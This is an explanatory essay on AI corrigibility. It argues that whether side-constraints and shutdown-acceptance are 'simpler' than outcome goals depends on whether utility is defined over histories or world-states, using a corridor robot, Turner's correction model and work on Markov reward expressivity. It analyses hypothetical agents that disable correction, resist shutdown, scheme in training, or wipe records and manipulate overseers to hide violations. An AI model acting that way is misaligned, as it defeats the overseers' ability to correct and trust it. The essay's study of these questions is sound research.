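# Side-constraints and corrigibility as utility functions: why it matters whether utility is defined over histories or world-states

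## What is being compared when outcome goals are called simpler than constraints?

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might care about, with higher numbers for the things it ranks higher. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, use them to describe the goals an artificial agent might have.

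People disagree about what sort of goal a learning machine is likely to end up with. It might acquire a goal about results alone, such as a world with as many paperclips in it as possible, or one that includes limits on its own conduct and a readiness to let people stop it. A common argument is that the first is more likely because it is simpler, since a result takes few words to specify, the limits take many, and learning tends to favour whatever takes few. But which goal is simpler depends on what the utility function can assign numbers to.

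### Agents, histories and utilities

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has seen. At each step it takes an action (a1, a2, ...) and then receives an observation (o1, o2, ...). A history is the full sequence a1, o1, a2, o2, and so on, up to the last observation. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every partial history it might have seen, including those that never occur. For example, a chess player's policy includes replies to moves that no opponent will ever make.

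A world-state is a snapshot of the world at one time. It need not record how the world got that way, just as a photograph of a clean car does not show who washed it.

Every utility function has a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. The domain might be final world-states, or it might be histories. An outcome-based utility depends only on the world-state reached. A history-based utility may depend on any feature of the history, including the agent's own actions. The two are connected by a function called the state readout, which computes the resulting world-state from a history. If r is the readout and V assigns numbers to world-states, then

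U(h) = V(r(h))

gives every history h a number that depends on nothing except where h ended up. An outcome-based utility is therefore one special kind of history-based utility.

Agents rarely know which history their policy will produce, because chance has a hand in what they observe. The standard remedy is to average. The expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h),

where the sum runs over all histories and P(h | π) is the probability of history h when the agent follows π. A policy that brings a utility of 10 with probability 0.7, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 7. An agent that maximises expected utility takes it over a certain 6.

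An agent can fit this formula without caring about results. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is narrower than maximising expected utility, since every policy maximises some utility function over histories. Here, "outcome goal" has the narrower meaning of a goal that can be written as a utility function over outcomes.

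### Limits on conduct and readiness to stop

A side-constraint is a limit on what the agent itself may do, whatever good would come of breaking it. For example, someone keeps a side-constraint if she refuses to lie even when one lie of hers would stop three other people from lying. She would tell that lie if her goal were to minimise the number of lies in the world.

Moral philosophers call duties of this kind deontological, and some writers on AI want machines to have them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* bases much of its case for safety on an AI's motives to reject options for rogue behaviour. These motives are "applied centrally to actions rather than long-term outcomes".

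Deference means letting an authorised person's decision override the agent's own choice of action. A taxi driver defers by taking the bridge when the passenger asks, even though the driver thinks the ring road is quicker. Shutdown-acceptance means stopping when instructed, without trying to prevent or cause the instruction. A footballer meets this condition if she walks off when the coach calls her in, and didn't hide beforehand to avoid being called off or fake a limp to get a rest.

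Corrigibility is openness to correction in general, and it includes deference and accepting shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, counts goals as corrigible if they "allow changes requested through designated channels". On his website TurnTrout, the researcher Alex Turner defines a corrigible agent as one that should be willing to let people modify its policy and should have no incentive to manipulate them.

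An agent with only an outcome goal has reason to be incorrigible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the example of a pill that makes people want to commit murder. A person who objects to murder will refuse the pill, however much she would enjoy herself after taking it, because she judges the offer by her current values. Most goals give an agent a similar reason to resist change, since it is more likely to achieve its present goal if nobody replaces that goal or switches the agent off.

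### Description cost

The description length of something is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in its shortest specification in a stated language. In most languages, a short instruction can produce a string of a million zeros, so the string's description length is small. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs close to a million bits, because nothing much shorter will reproduce it.

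Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea exact. Fix a universal machine M, that is, a computer that can run any program. The complexity of x relative to M is

K_M(x) = min { length(p) : M(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program p that makes M output x. For a utility function, the program to look for is the shortest one that returns the right number for every member of the domain.

The choice of machine M sometimes matters. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that discussions of complexity often pass over this choice because it changes the answer only by a constant. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a suitable prefix, so K_M(x) ≤ K_N(x) + c, where c is the length of the prefix and does not depend on x. Carlsmith is reasonably unsure when such constants matter to an argument about the goals of AI systems. If two goals differ by five bits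 on one machine and the prefix is several hundred bits long, their order may well be reversed on the other machine. K is also uncomputable, so a figure for the complexity of a particular goal is usually the length of the shortest program that somebody has found, and a shorter one may exist.

What turns lengths into likelihoods is a rule that weights each candidate x in proportion to 2^(−K(x)). One way to picture it is to write a program by tossing a coin for every bit. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), and each further bit is one more toss that has to land the right way. So if one goal costs K bits and another costs k bits more, the ratio of their weights is

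2^(−(K+k)) / 2^(−K) = 2^(−k).

Under this rule, each extra bit halves a goal's weight. Ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth, and twenty to about a millionth, so even a short additional clause greatly reduces the weight.

### The argument from simplicity

With these terms the line of thought about paperclips becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Learning favours simple goals. Among goals that would lead to equally good performance in training, it tends to arrive at one with a low description cost.
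2. Outcome goals are simple.
3. Side-constraints, deference and shutdown-acceptance add bits.
4. Therefore unconstrained outcome goals are the default, and a learner will acquire the constraints only if something else makes up for the extra bits.

The argument above is a composite, and the writers closest to it hold positions that differ from it. Carlsmith discusses a calculation by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a model's picture of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and lets only the goal vary. Hubinger is asking whether training produces schemers, meaning models that behave well in training in order to get power later. A great many goals can motivate scheming, so if training favors short goals, there are many such goals it could select. Like the argument above, this one moves from "shorter" to "likelier", but it compares schemers with other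 models.

Yudkowsky and Soares call corrigibility "anti-natural" and think that special exceptions for human correction are more fragile than a unified set of dispositions. But their main reason is that solving hard problems largely consists of finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's restriction is one more obstacle. This claim about how effective thinking works could be true even if premise 3 were false.

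*Foom and Doom 2* traces Yudkowsky's view of corrigibility to a broader expectation he seems to hold, that a superintelligent AI will behave like a pure consequentialist (an agent that chooses actions wholly by their results), at least as a strong default unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. A commenter on the essay objects that Yudkowsky never says all of such a system's preferences would concern future outcomes. Grace reaches a weaker conclusion with an argument that does not depend on how many bits it takes to specify a goal. She argues that an agent with conflicting preferences wastes effort and so has a reason to revise them, and she guesses that the revisions will tend to make it more goal-directed.

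In favour of premise 1, Carlsmith is most persuaded by the argument that a neural network has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work. He also mentions experimental evidence that networks with randomly drawn parameters compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. A theoretical result, the Levin bound, also supports the premise. It states that the probability of drawing parameters that implement a function f is at most 2^(−K(f)+O(1)), where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound provides very little information, because one can construct the short codes from the same distribution they are supposed to explain.

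A footnote in *Scheming AIs* raises a further difficulty about goals. If training leans towards simple functions because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, that is a good reason to expect a model's beliefs to be simple, since beliefs can be right or wrong about the world. The explanation does not readily extend to goals, which have nothing comparable to be right about unless some form of moral realism is true.

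Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, any of which could in principle become its goal. A 50-bit label is enough to distinguish each concept from the rest. If each bit takes up one parameter, and the best-behaved goal has a label of roughly average length, then replacing it with the simplest goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the differences in simplicity are probably very small. Under the 2^(−k) rule, however, a difference of 50 bits is a factor of about a quadrillion. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. He is also wary of what a very strong preference for simplicity would predict. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model that spent its whole training collecting gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen. Premise 1 is at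 best unsettled, and the rest of the argument is worth examining only if we suppose that some version of it holds.

Premise 2 is too broad. Bringing about the world that humans would most like is also an outcome goal, and it may take an enormously long description to specify. *Complexity of value*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes human values as containing many independent "gears" with no simple core. The argument requires only that some outcome goals be short to specify, and a goal defined by the number of paperclips or hydrogen atoms seems a fair candidate.

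That leaves premise 3, which needs testing even though it can look obvious because adding a clause to a sentence makes the sentence longer. Premises 2 and 3 have to hold in the same language, and the ranking of the goals depends on whether that language describes utility functions over world-states or over histories.

### A robot in a corridor

In a small example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It takes three steps. At each step it either waits or moves one cell along, then sees a light that is green or red with equal probability, whatever the robot has done so far.

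A history of this robot has six entries, an action and a colour for each of three steps. One such history is move, green, wait, red, move, green. The final world-state is only the robot's position. That position equals the number of moves, so the state readout counts them, and this example ends in cell 2.

The outcome goal is to end in cell 3. The side-constraint is never to move on step 2, whatever cell the robot could reach by moving. The shutdown rule is to wait on every step after the first red light. If that light comes on step 1, the robot must wait on steps 2 and 3, and if it comes on step 2, the robot must wait on step 3. A first red light on step 3 comes too late to make a difference.

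The light represents an operator who may order the robot to stop. Because the robot cannot influence the light, the rule captures only half of accepting shutdown, which is stopping when signalled. Studying an agent that blocks or provokes the signal would require giving the robot a way to influence the light.

The sample history misses the outcome goal by one cell. It satisfies the side-constraint because the robot waited on step 2, but it breaks the shutdown rule because the robot moved on step 3 after seeing red.

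## Why does every policy maximise some utility function over histories?

The shutdown rule in the corridor concerns what the robot does after a red light, and you can't tell from its final cell whether it complied. But there is still a utility function that the robot can maximise only by obeying the rule. You can construct such a function for any policy by giving the agent a point each time it does what the policy prescribes.

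### The construction and its proof

Take any policy π. Let h be the history so far and a the action the agent takes next, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if π would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of these points over all its steps, and it depends only on the full history. This is the policy-matching utility for π, in the form Rohin Shah gave in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018).

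To see that π is optimal, suppose every run lasts n steps. Each step adds at most 1 to the utility, so no policy can average more than n. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, whatever it observes, so its utility is always n, the maximum.

A policy that departs from π with positive probability has strictly lower expected utility. Each departure loses one point, which later steps cannot make up because each adds at most 1, so the policy's expected utility is n minus the expected number of departures. The only policies that do as well as π are therefore those whose observable behaviour is identical to π's.

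### Two robots

Many policies satisfy the shutdown rule. One is to move until the first red light and wait from then on. Its policy-matching utility gives a point for moving on step 1. On step 2, it gives a point for moving after green or waiting after red. On step 3, it gives a point for moving if both lights so far were green, and for waiting otherwise.

A robot that follows this policy always earns 3 points, and it ends in cell 1, 2 or 3 depending on the lights. A robot that always moves matches the policy every time on step 1, half the time on step 2, and a quarter of the time on step 3. It averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 points, even though it reaches cell 3 every time.

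This utility is stricter than the rule because it gives no point to a robot that waits after a green light, which the rule allows. A utility that rewards obedience itself gives 1 to every history in H, the set of histories that obey the rule, and 0 to the rest. The corridor has 64 possible histories (eight sequences of actions times eight of colours), and 32 of them are in H. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a set of this kind to defend its plan to train agents on a learned reward function. Its H contains the histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends, and the paper argues that a suitable reward function exists provided H is not empty.

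The construction works equally well for pointless behaviour. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times, writes down "wait, move, wait", and builds a robot that follows the list and ignores the lights. The matching utility function gives one point for each step at which a robot takes the listed action. This robot gets all 3 points, and a robot that heads for cell 3 gets 1. Grace makes the same point with a creature that twitches on the ground.

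### Runs that end early

The proof assumed that every run has the same number of steps. Suppose the twitching robot has a much longer list and a battery that lasts ten steps. Plugging itself in is not on the list, but if it did so on the tenth step, it could run for a hundred more. The robot earns 10 points if it sticks to the list, and would earn 9 + 100 = 109 if it plugged itself in.

So the twitching policy no longer maximises its policy-matching utility. An agent that did maximise it would look after its battery, for the same reason as any other agent that gains from staying switched on.

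We can fix this by making a departure forfeit all later points. With this change, plugging in earns 9 points and the list earns 10. In general, an agent that departs from π earns the same as π before that step and nothing from that step on, while π earns at least one more point. This holds however long the run would have been.

A variant gives one point at the end of a history, only if it never departs from the policy. Daniel Dewey, whom Leike and colleagues credit with the first formal treatment of the alignment problem, used this version in 2011.

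### Policies that toss coins

A policy as defined so far names one action for each history. Leike and colleagues use a more general definition, on which a policy gives a probability for each possible action. Consider a robot that moves with probability 0.7 and waits with probability 0.3. If moving leads to an expected utility of m and waiting to w, the robot's expected utility is

0.7 × m + 0.3 × w.

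A weighted average of m and w cannot exceed the larger of the two. If m is larger than w, the robot would do better to move every time. If they are equal, moving every time does just as well. A utility function can therefore make the randomising policy optimal, for instance by assigning one point to any action the policy might take. But it can't make that policy the only optimal one, so it doesn't determine the figure of 0.7.

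One way to keep the result is to include the random outcome in the history. If the robot sees a random number from 1 to 10 before each step, and that number counts as an observation, then "move on 1 to 7, wait on 8 to 10" is an ordinary policy and the original proof applies.

Policies that use a pseudo-random generator need no such change, because the generator always produces the same random-looking numbers from the same starting value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the same 1-or-0 construction in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and note that their framework covers these policies too.

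### How finely should we divide outcomes?

Philosophers had already encountered this freedom in a different form when they asked what counts as the same outcome. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly.

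These preferences are circular, so no assignment of numbers to the three options can represent them. They violate transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Maurice can reply that staying at home when the alternative was Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. He then has four outcomes, which he can rank from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

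If Maurice may divide outcomes like this whenever he likes, nobody can ever show that his preferences are inconsistent. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, calls the move fine individuation and worries that it makes the axioms of decision theory trivial. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. She looks inconsistent only if Monday's Y is the same thing as Tuesday's Y. The two were offered at different times and with different alternatives, so her choices alone cannot show that they were the same to her.

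Dreier would ask her whether she was drawing such distinctions. Broome would allow a distinction only where it would be rational to prefer one of the two outcomes to the other. Dreier's remedy needs the woman's testimony, and Broome's needs a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, neither of which is in her choices.

A utility function over histories distinguishes outcomes as finely as possible, since two histories that differ in a single action count as different outcomes. Suppose a trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. If he values only fruit and money, he has lost three cents. If he values making that series of trades, he has spent the three cents on something he wanted.

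### Shah's argument

Shah used the construction to attack a simple argument that superintelligent agents would be dangerous. It starts from coherence arguments, which claim that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and in at least one situation would certainly do better. A superintelligent agent should make no such mistake that people could notice, because the agent could notice it too. So people should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser, and many believe that expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

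Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent will look like a utility maximiser but denies that this makes it dangerous. He argues that the familiar dangers come from goal-directed agents and explicit reward maximisers, and that the coherence theorems do not imply that an AI must be either. An agent that only carries out a fixed list of twitches also maximises some utility function over histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* similarly describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate.

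The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Shah argues that the theorem still excludes some preferences, even though every policy maximises some utility function over histories, because most of the axioms are about lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. For example, if someone prefers A to B but would rather have a coin toss between B and C than one between A and C, no assignment of numbers to A, B and C fits those preferences. An observer who only watches an agent act in a world without chance never sees it choose between lotteries. That leaves only transitivity to check, which the observer can always satisfy by ranking the history that occurred above the others.

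Shah argues only that we can't infer goal-directedness from intelligence alone. He treats whether people are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that his argument is technically sound but objects that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In 2026, commenters on Shah's post discussed a related objection, that training would remove strange preferences about histories.

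The construction shows that if utility can depend on anything, every behaviour is consistent with maximising utility. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires a further assumption, such as that its utility depends only on world-states or that its utility function is short.

### What the construction costs

The policy-matching utility is never much longer than the policy. Suppose a program computes π. To compute the utility, add a few lines that run this program on the history so far, compare its answer with the action the agent took, and print 1 or 0. The extra lines are the same for every policy, so

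K(U_π) ≤ K(π) + c,

where c is their length.

The utility is never much shorter than the policy either. Given a program for U_π, one can recover π by trying each action in turn and taking the one that scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann call a procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward a greedy planner, and observe that in most programming languages it needs little more than a loop, a comparison and a variable for the best action so far. The two lengths therefore differ by at most a constant, so rewriting a policy as a utility function in this way doesn't compress it. The matching utility is short for a policy like "move until the first red light, then wait", but takes about a million bits for a policy that is a list of a million coin tosses.

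Perhaps some other utility function would describe the twitching robot more cheaply. A second bound limits how far that can go. Take any utility function U, a model of the environment, and a planner that works out which action has the highest expected utility and settles ties by a fixed rule. Run together, they produce a policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(planner) + K(environment model) + c.

(The constant c may differ from the one above, and the programs have to be written so that the machine can tell where each one ends.)

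This bound explains how a policy that looks complicated can have low K. A table of a perfect chess player's replies would be astronomically long, but a short program containing the rules of chess, a definition of winning and an exhaustive search can compute the whole table. The program would take far too long to run in practice, but this doesn't affect K, which measures only program length.

For the robot with a million coin tosses, K(π) is close to a million bits. If the planner, the environment model and the constant together account for 10,000 bits, then by the bound the remaining bits, about 990,000, must come from U, whichever utility function we choose.

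A utility function that assigns 0 to every history takes almost no bits to specify, and every policy maximises it, including the twitching one. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which assigns value only to the state at a final time, notes the corresponding case in which every final state has the same value. But a planner that values every history equally will produce that particular list of twitches only if its tie-breaking rule contains the list, so the million bits are then needed to specify the planner instead of the utility function.

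Most policies are at least as hard to describe briefly as the list of coin tosses. In the corridor, a policy must specify an action for each of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 partial histories, so a table of 21 bits can describe any policy. With 20 steps the table has about 367 billion entries, and with 200 steps it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost none of these tables has a description much shorter than itself, so nobody could build a robot that followed a typical one. Every robot that people do build has a policy with a comparatively short description, and knowing that all policies maximise some utility function doesn't help us work out which short descriptions are likely.

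### Fitting an agent and explaining it

The policy-matching utility has been compared to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole, because we must already know what the agent would do to say which histories score 1. If we lengthen the corridor to six cells and allow five steps, the utility "end in the last cell" still implies that the robot should keep moving, whereas a policy-matching utility for the old corridor has no values for the new histories. Armstrong and Mindermann mention transfer to new environments as one reason researchers often prefer learning a reward function to imitating a policy.

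A utility function can also fit everything an agent does without being part of how the agent works. Arbital's *Expected utility agent* warns against confusing an agent that "can be viewed as" an expected utility maximiser with one that "is" an expected utility maximiser. One twitching robot might read the next entry on its list and carry it out. Another might score each available action, giving 1 to the action that matches the next entry and 0 to the rest, and then take the action with the highest score. The two robots behave identically, but only the second calculates utilities, and it has to read the list first to do so.

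## What can a utility function over world-states not express?

The policy-matching utility works for any robot because it compares each action with the policy. A utility over world-states depends only on the final state, so it assigns the same value to any two histories that end in the same state.

### Different routes to the same cell

Suppose the robot in the corridor sees three green lights. If it moves, waits and moves, it ends in cell 2. If it moves, moves and waits, it also ends in cell 2, but it has broken the side-constraint by moving on step 2. An outcome-based utility assigns both runs the same value, V(2), so it can't rank the run that obeys the constraint higher, whatever V is.

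The state readout sorts the corridor's 64 histories into four groups, one for each final cell:

| Final cell | Histories | Obey the side-constraint | Obey the shutdown rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

A utility function over final cells gives the same number to every history that ends in the same cell. It can therefore separate obedience from disobedience only if no cell has both obedient and disobedient histories ending in it. Under either rule, cells 1 and 2 have both, so the function cannot separate them.

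The AI researcher Max Harms gives a similar example, in which an agent on a grid should eat all the apples but, more importantly, never come within five squares of a flag. He sees no way to turn this goal into a ranking of end states, because it depends on where the agent has been. But he guesses that such an agent would be easy to build, by machine learning or plain programming. If he is right, a goal can be easy to give to a machine even when it can't be expressed as a ranking of end states.

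Harms once thought that "anti-natural", as applied to corrigibility, meant roughly this. After a long conversation with Soares, he now takes the word to mean something closer to "opposed to instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

### Why no ranking of cells produces the shutdown rule

Take the policy of moving until the first red light and then waiting. Let u(0), u(1), u(2) and u(3) be the utilities of the four cells, and suppose the robot has moved once and seen red. It is in cell 1 with two steps left, so it can still end in cell 1, 2 or 3. Waiting is strictly best only if u(1) exceeds both u(2) and u(3).

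Now suppose the first light was green. The robot is in the same cell, with the same number of steps left and the same three cells within reach. Since u(1) is still the largest of the three numbers, the robot will stay in cell 1, although the policy requires it to move on. So no choice of the four numbers makes this policy strictly optimal.

Allowing ties doesn't help much. After red, u(1) must now be at least as large as u(2) and u(3). After green, the policy moves to cell 2 and then has an equal chance of stopping there or going on to cell 3, so we also need

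½ × u(2) + ½ × u(3) ≥ u(1).

Both conditions hold only if u(1), u(2) and u(3) are equal. But then a robot that ignores the lights and always moves does just as well as one that stops on red.

A utility function over final cells guarantees obedience to both rules if and only if u(0) is strictly the largest value, in which case the robot never moves. If cell 1 is among the best cells, the robot can reach it by moving only on step 2, or by moving only on step 3 after two red lights. If cell 2 is among the best, it can wait once and then move twice, and if cell 3 is, it can move every time. Each of these policies is optimal and breaks at least one of the rules.

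### Turner's correction model

The robot in the corridor can't do anything about the light, but in 2021 Turner studied a model in which an agent can prevent people from correcting it. The model has three places in a row, A, B and C, and the agent starts at B. It has ten time steps and receives a reward R only for the state it is in at the end.

On the first step, the agent can choose an action called "disable". If it does, nobody can correct it, and it moves freely among the three places until time runs out. If it does anything else, people correct it, and it must follow a policy they chose, such as going to A and staying there.

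Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies doesn't disable, and strictly corrigible if none of them does. Suppose that R depends only on the place where the agent ends up, and that people would send it to A. Accepting the correction earns R(A). Disabling earns the largest of R(A), R(B) and R(C), because the agent has time to reach whichever place it likes. Strict corrigibility would require

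R(A) > max { R(A), R(B), R(C) },

which is impossible because R(A) is one of the numbers on the right. An agent that wants to be at A can disable the correction and walk there itself.

Weak corrigibility is possible, but only if R(A) is at least as large as R(B) and R(C). People also want to be able to send the agent to B or C if they change their minds. An agent that is weakly corrigible to all three corrections must have R(A) = R(B) = R(C), so it accepts correction because it doesn't care where it ends up. As Turner notes, if people can correct the agent to go somewhere, it already wanted to go there. (He also counts how few reward functions make accepting a correction optimal.)

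The result changes if the final state shows whether people corrected the agent. Each of the three places then has a corrected and an uncorrected version, which makes six final states. If every corrected version has a higher reward than every uncorrected one, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three corrections. Turner objects that such an agent would also manipulate people into correcting it when they hadn't planned to.

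He concludes that strict corrigibility to many different corrections is incoherent as a preference over final states, in the sense of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Koen Holtman, another corrigibility researcher, replied that an "outcome" in that theorem can be either the final state or the whole trajectory of events, and that the incoherence proof works only for final states. Producing this kind of corrigibility by adding terms to a utility function will often require the function to score the whole trajectory, perhaps including the actions.

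Holtman is right about the scope of the proof. Suppose the rewards for places lie between 0 and 1, and the agent loses 10 points if it ever disables correction. The agent then gets at least 0 if it accepts a correction and at most −9 if it disables correction, so it is strictly corrigible to all three corrections.

Turner had considered a penalty like this and called it "a hacky prohibition". Holtman answered that the proof suggests such prohibitions may be necessary, because corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, not the state it ends up in. The penalty relies on someone labelling the forbidden action in advance, but a real agent might avoid correction in ways nobody has labelled.

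In 2023 Turner added a note calling his analysis "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that rewards in training change a network's parameters and needn't become its goals, and that real policies are not optimal. These are good reasons not to use the model to predict what a trained system will do, but they don't affect the result about which preferences a utility function over final states can express.

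### Rewards at every step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, which it usually receives at every step. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. The agent maximises the total reward, usually discounting later rewards.

This allows more than a utility over final states does, because a designer can penalise an action when the agent takes it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct a reward that makes any given rule optimal, if the rule assigns one action to each state. The reward works like the policy-matching utility, with −1 in place of 0.

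Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One kind of task they study is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if every policy in it is optimal and every other policy is worse. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must use each action in exactly one state.

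A robot that should water a plant once a day, in either the morning or the evening, has a task like this. Its states are morning and evening, and its actions are watering and skipping. Let w₁ and s₁ be the rewards for watering and skipping in the morning, and w₂ and s₂ the rewards in the evening, with any discount already applied. The two acceptable policies earn w₁ + s₂ and s₁ + w₂ each day. Watering twice earns w₁ + w₂, and never watering earns s₁ + s₂. The two pairs have the same sum:

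(w₁ + s₂) + (s₁ + w₂) = (w₁ + w₂) + (s₁ + s₂).

If both acceptable policies earn the maximum m, then the other two earn 2m between them. Neither can earn more than m, so each earns exactly m, and drowning the plant or letting it dry out scores as well as watering it once. A utility function over histories can avoid this by giving 1 to each day with a single watering and 0 to any other.

Abel and colleagues show that some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can choose the discount rate or how the environment responds to actions. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion of inexpressible sets grew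 as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The corridor's side-constraint runs into the same difficulty if the reward depends only on the robot's cell and action. Let W0 be the reward for waiting in cell 0, M0 the reward for moving from cell 0, and W1 the reward for waiting in cell 1. Without discounting, three of the robot's possible runs earn

- wait, wait, move: 2 × W0 + M0
- move, wait, wait: M0 + 2 × W1
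- wait, move, wait: W0 + M0 + W1.

Only the last run breaks the side-constraint, but its total utility is the average of the other two totals. If both runs that respect the constraint are optimal, the run that breaks it must be optimal too.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can represent a preference over histories. The preference must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be one step, and let A and B be two ways in which the run might continue after it. The fifth axiom implies that

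u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is the discount attached to the step, which can't be negative. So an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but can't reverse it. The policy of moving until the first red light requires a reversal. After "move, green" the robot should prefer moving again to waiting, and after "move, red" it should prefer waiting.

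A stricter test is whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, including the poor ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer this test because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment. The objectives they examine include maximising one reward provided that another reaches a threshold, which is a natural way to write down a constraint, and giving one reward absolute priority over another. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards does. In a weighted sum, enough of one reward makes up for a loss of another. Thresholds and absolute priorities have no such exchange rate, and no Markov reward reproduces either ranking except in degenerate cases.

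Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose a robot walks from a hall into a laboratory and stays there. It has followed the instruction if the door opens from both sides, but not if the door locks behind it. The robot's actions and observations may be the same in both cases, and a utility function over histories then gives them the same value. A designer who knows how the doors work in a particular building can write a reward that ranks policies correctly there, but no single reward does so for all buildings.

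Accepting shutdown may involve an instruction like this, because people want to be able to switch an AI off even if they never do. Turner's "attainable utility preservation" is a reward that depends on what is possible. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. With this penalty, the agent sometimes leaves its off-switch alone, though Turner doesn't consider the method a solution to corrigibility.

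### Adding a record to the state

When the missing information is about the past, we can add it to the state. For example, the corridor's final state could include a bit that is 1 if the robot ever moved after a red light and 0 otherwise. The utility could then be −1 if the bit is 1, and the number of the final cell if it is 0. After a red light, waiting earns at least 0 and moving earns −1. Before any red light, each move adds a point. The only optimal policy is therefore to move until the first red light and then wait. No utility function over the four cells alone could make this policy strictly optimal.

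A utility function that is 1 when the bit is 0 and 0 when the bit is 1 expresses the shutdown rule without rewarding high-numbered cells. Its optimal policies are exactly the obedient ones. The side-constraint can be expressed the same way, using the bit "moved on step 2" instead.

To keep the shutdown bit up to date during the run, something must also record whether a red light has appeared. This requires distinguishing three conditions: no red light yet, a red light with no move since, and a move after red. A device that switches among a fixed number of conditions is a finite automaton. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it a reward machine when they use it to assign rewards.

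*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a standard example in which an agent in an office has to complete three tasks in order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The agent's position doesn't show which tasks it has finished, but the reward machine's internal state does. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines can express the same objectives as regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Matching these patterns takes only a fixed amount of memory, so a reward machine could not check that a robot had waited exactly as often as it had moved if the run could be any length.

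How much to add is itself a research question. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for the coarsest addition to the physical state that still allows an agent to evaluate its preferences step by step. At the other extreme, the state could include a log of every action and every light, which would make it equivalent to a history. The corridor would then have 64 final states, one for each history, so a utility over final states could assign any number to any history. Every policy, including that of the robot with its list of twitches, would again maximise some outcome-based utility.

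It also matters whether the added bit is a fact about the past or a physical trace of it. Suppose a camera stores the bit, and the robot can wipe the camera. If the robot moves once after a red light and wipes the camera, the final state may be the same as if it had moved once before the light and then stopped. A commenter on Turner's model describes a similar case, in which someone is about to change her mind and correct an agent. The agent could manipulate her into doing so a little earlier, then erase her memory of the manipulation. If the end results are identical, a utility function over final states gives the agent no reason to leave her alone.

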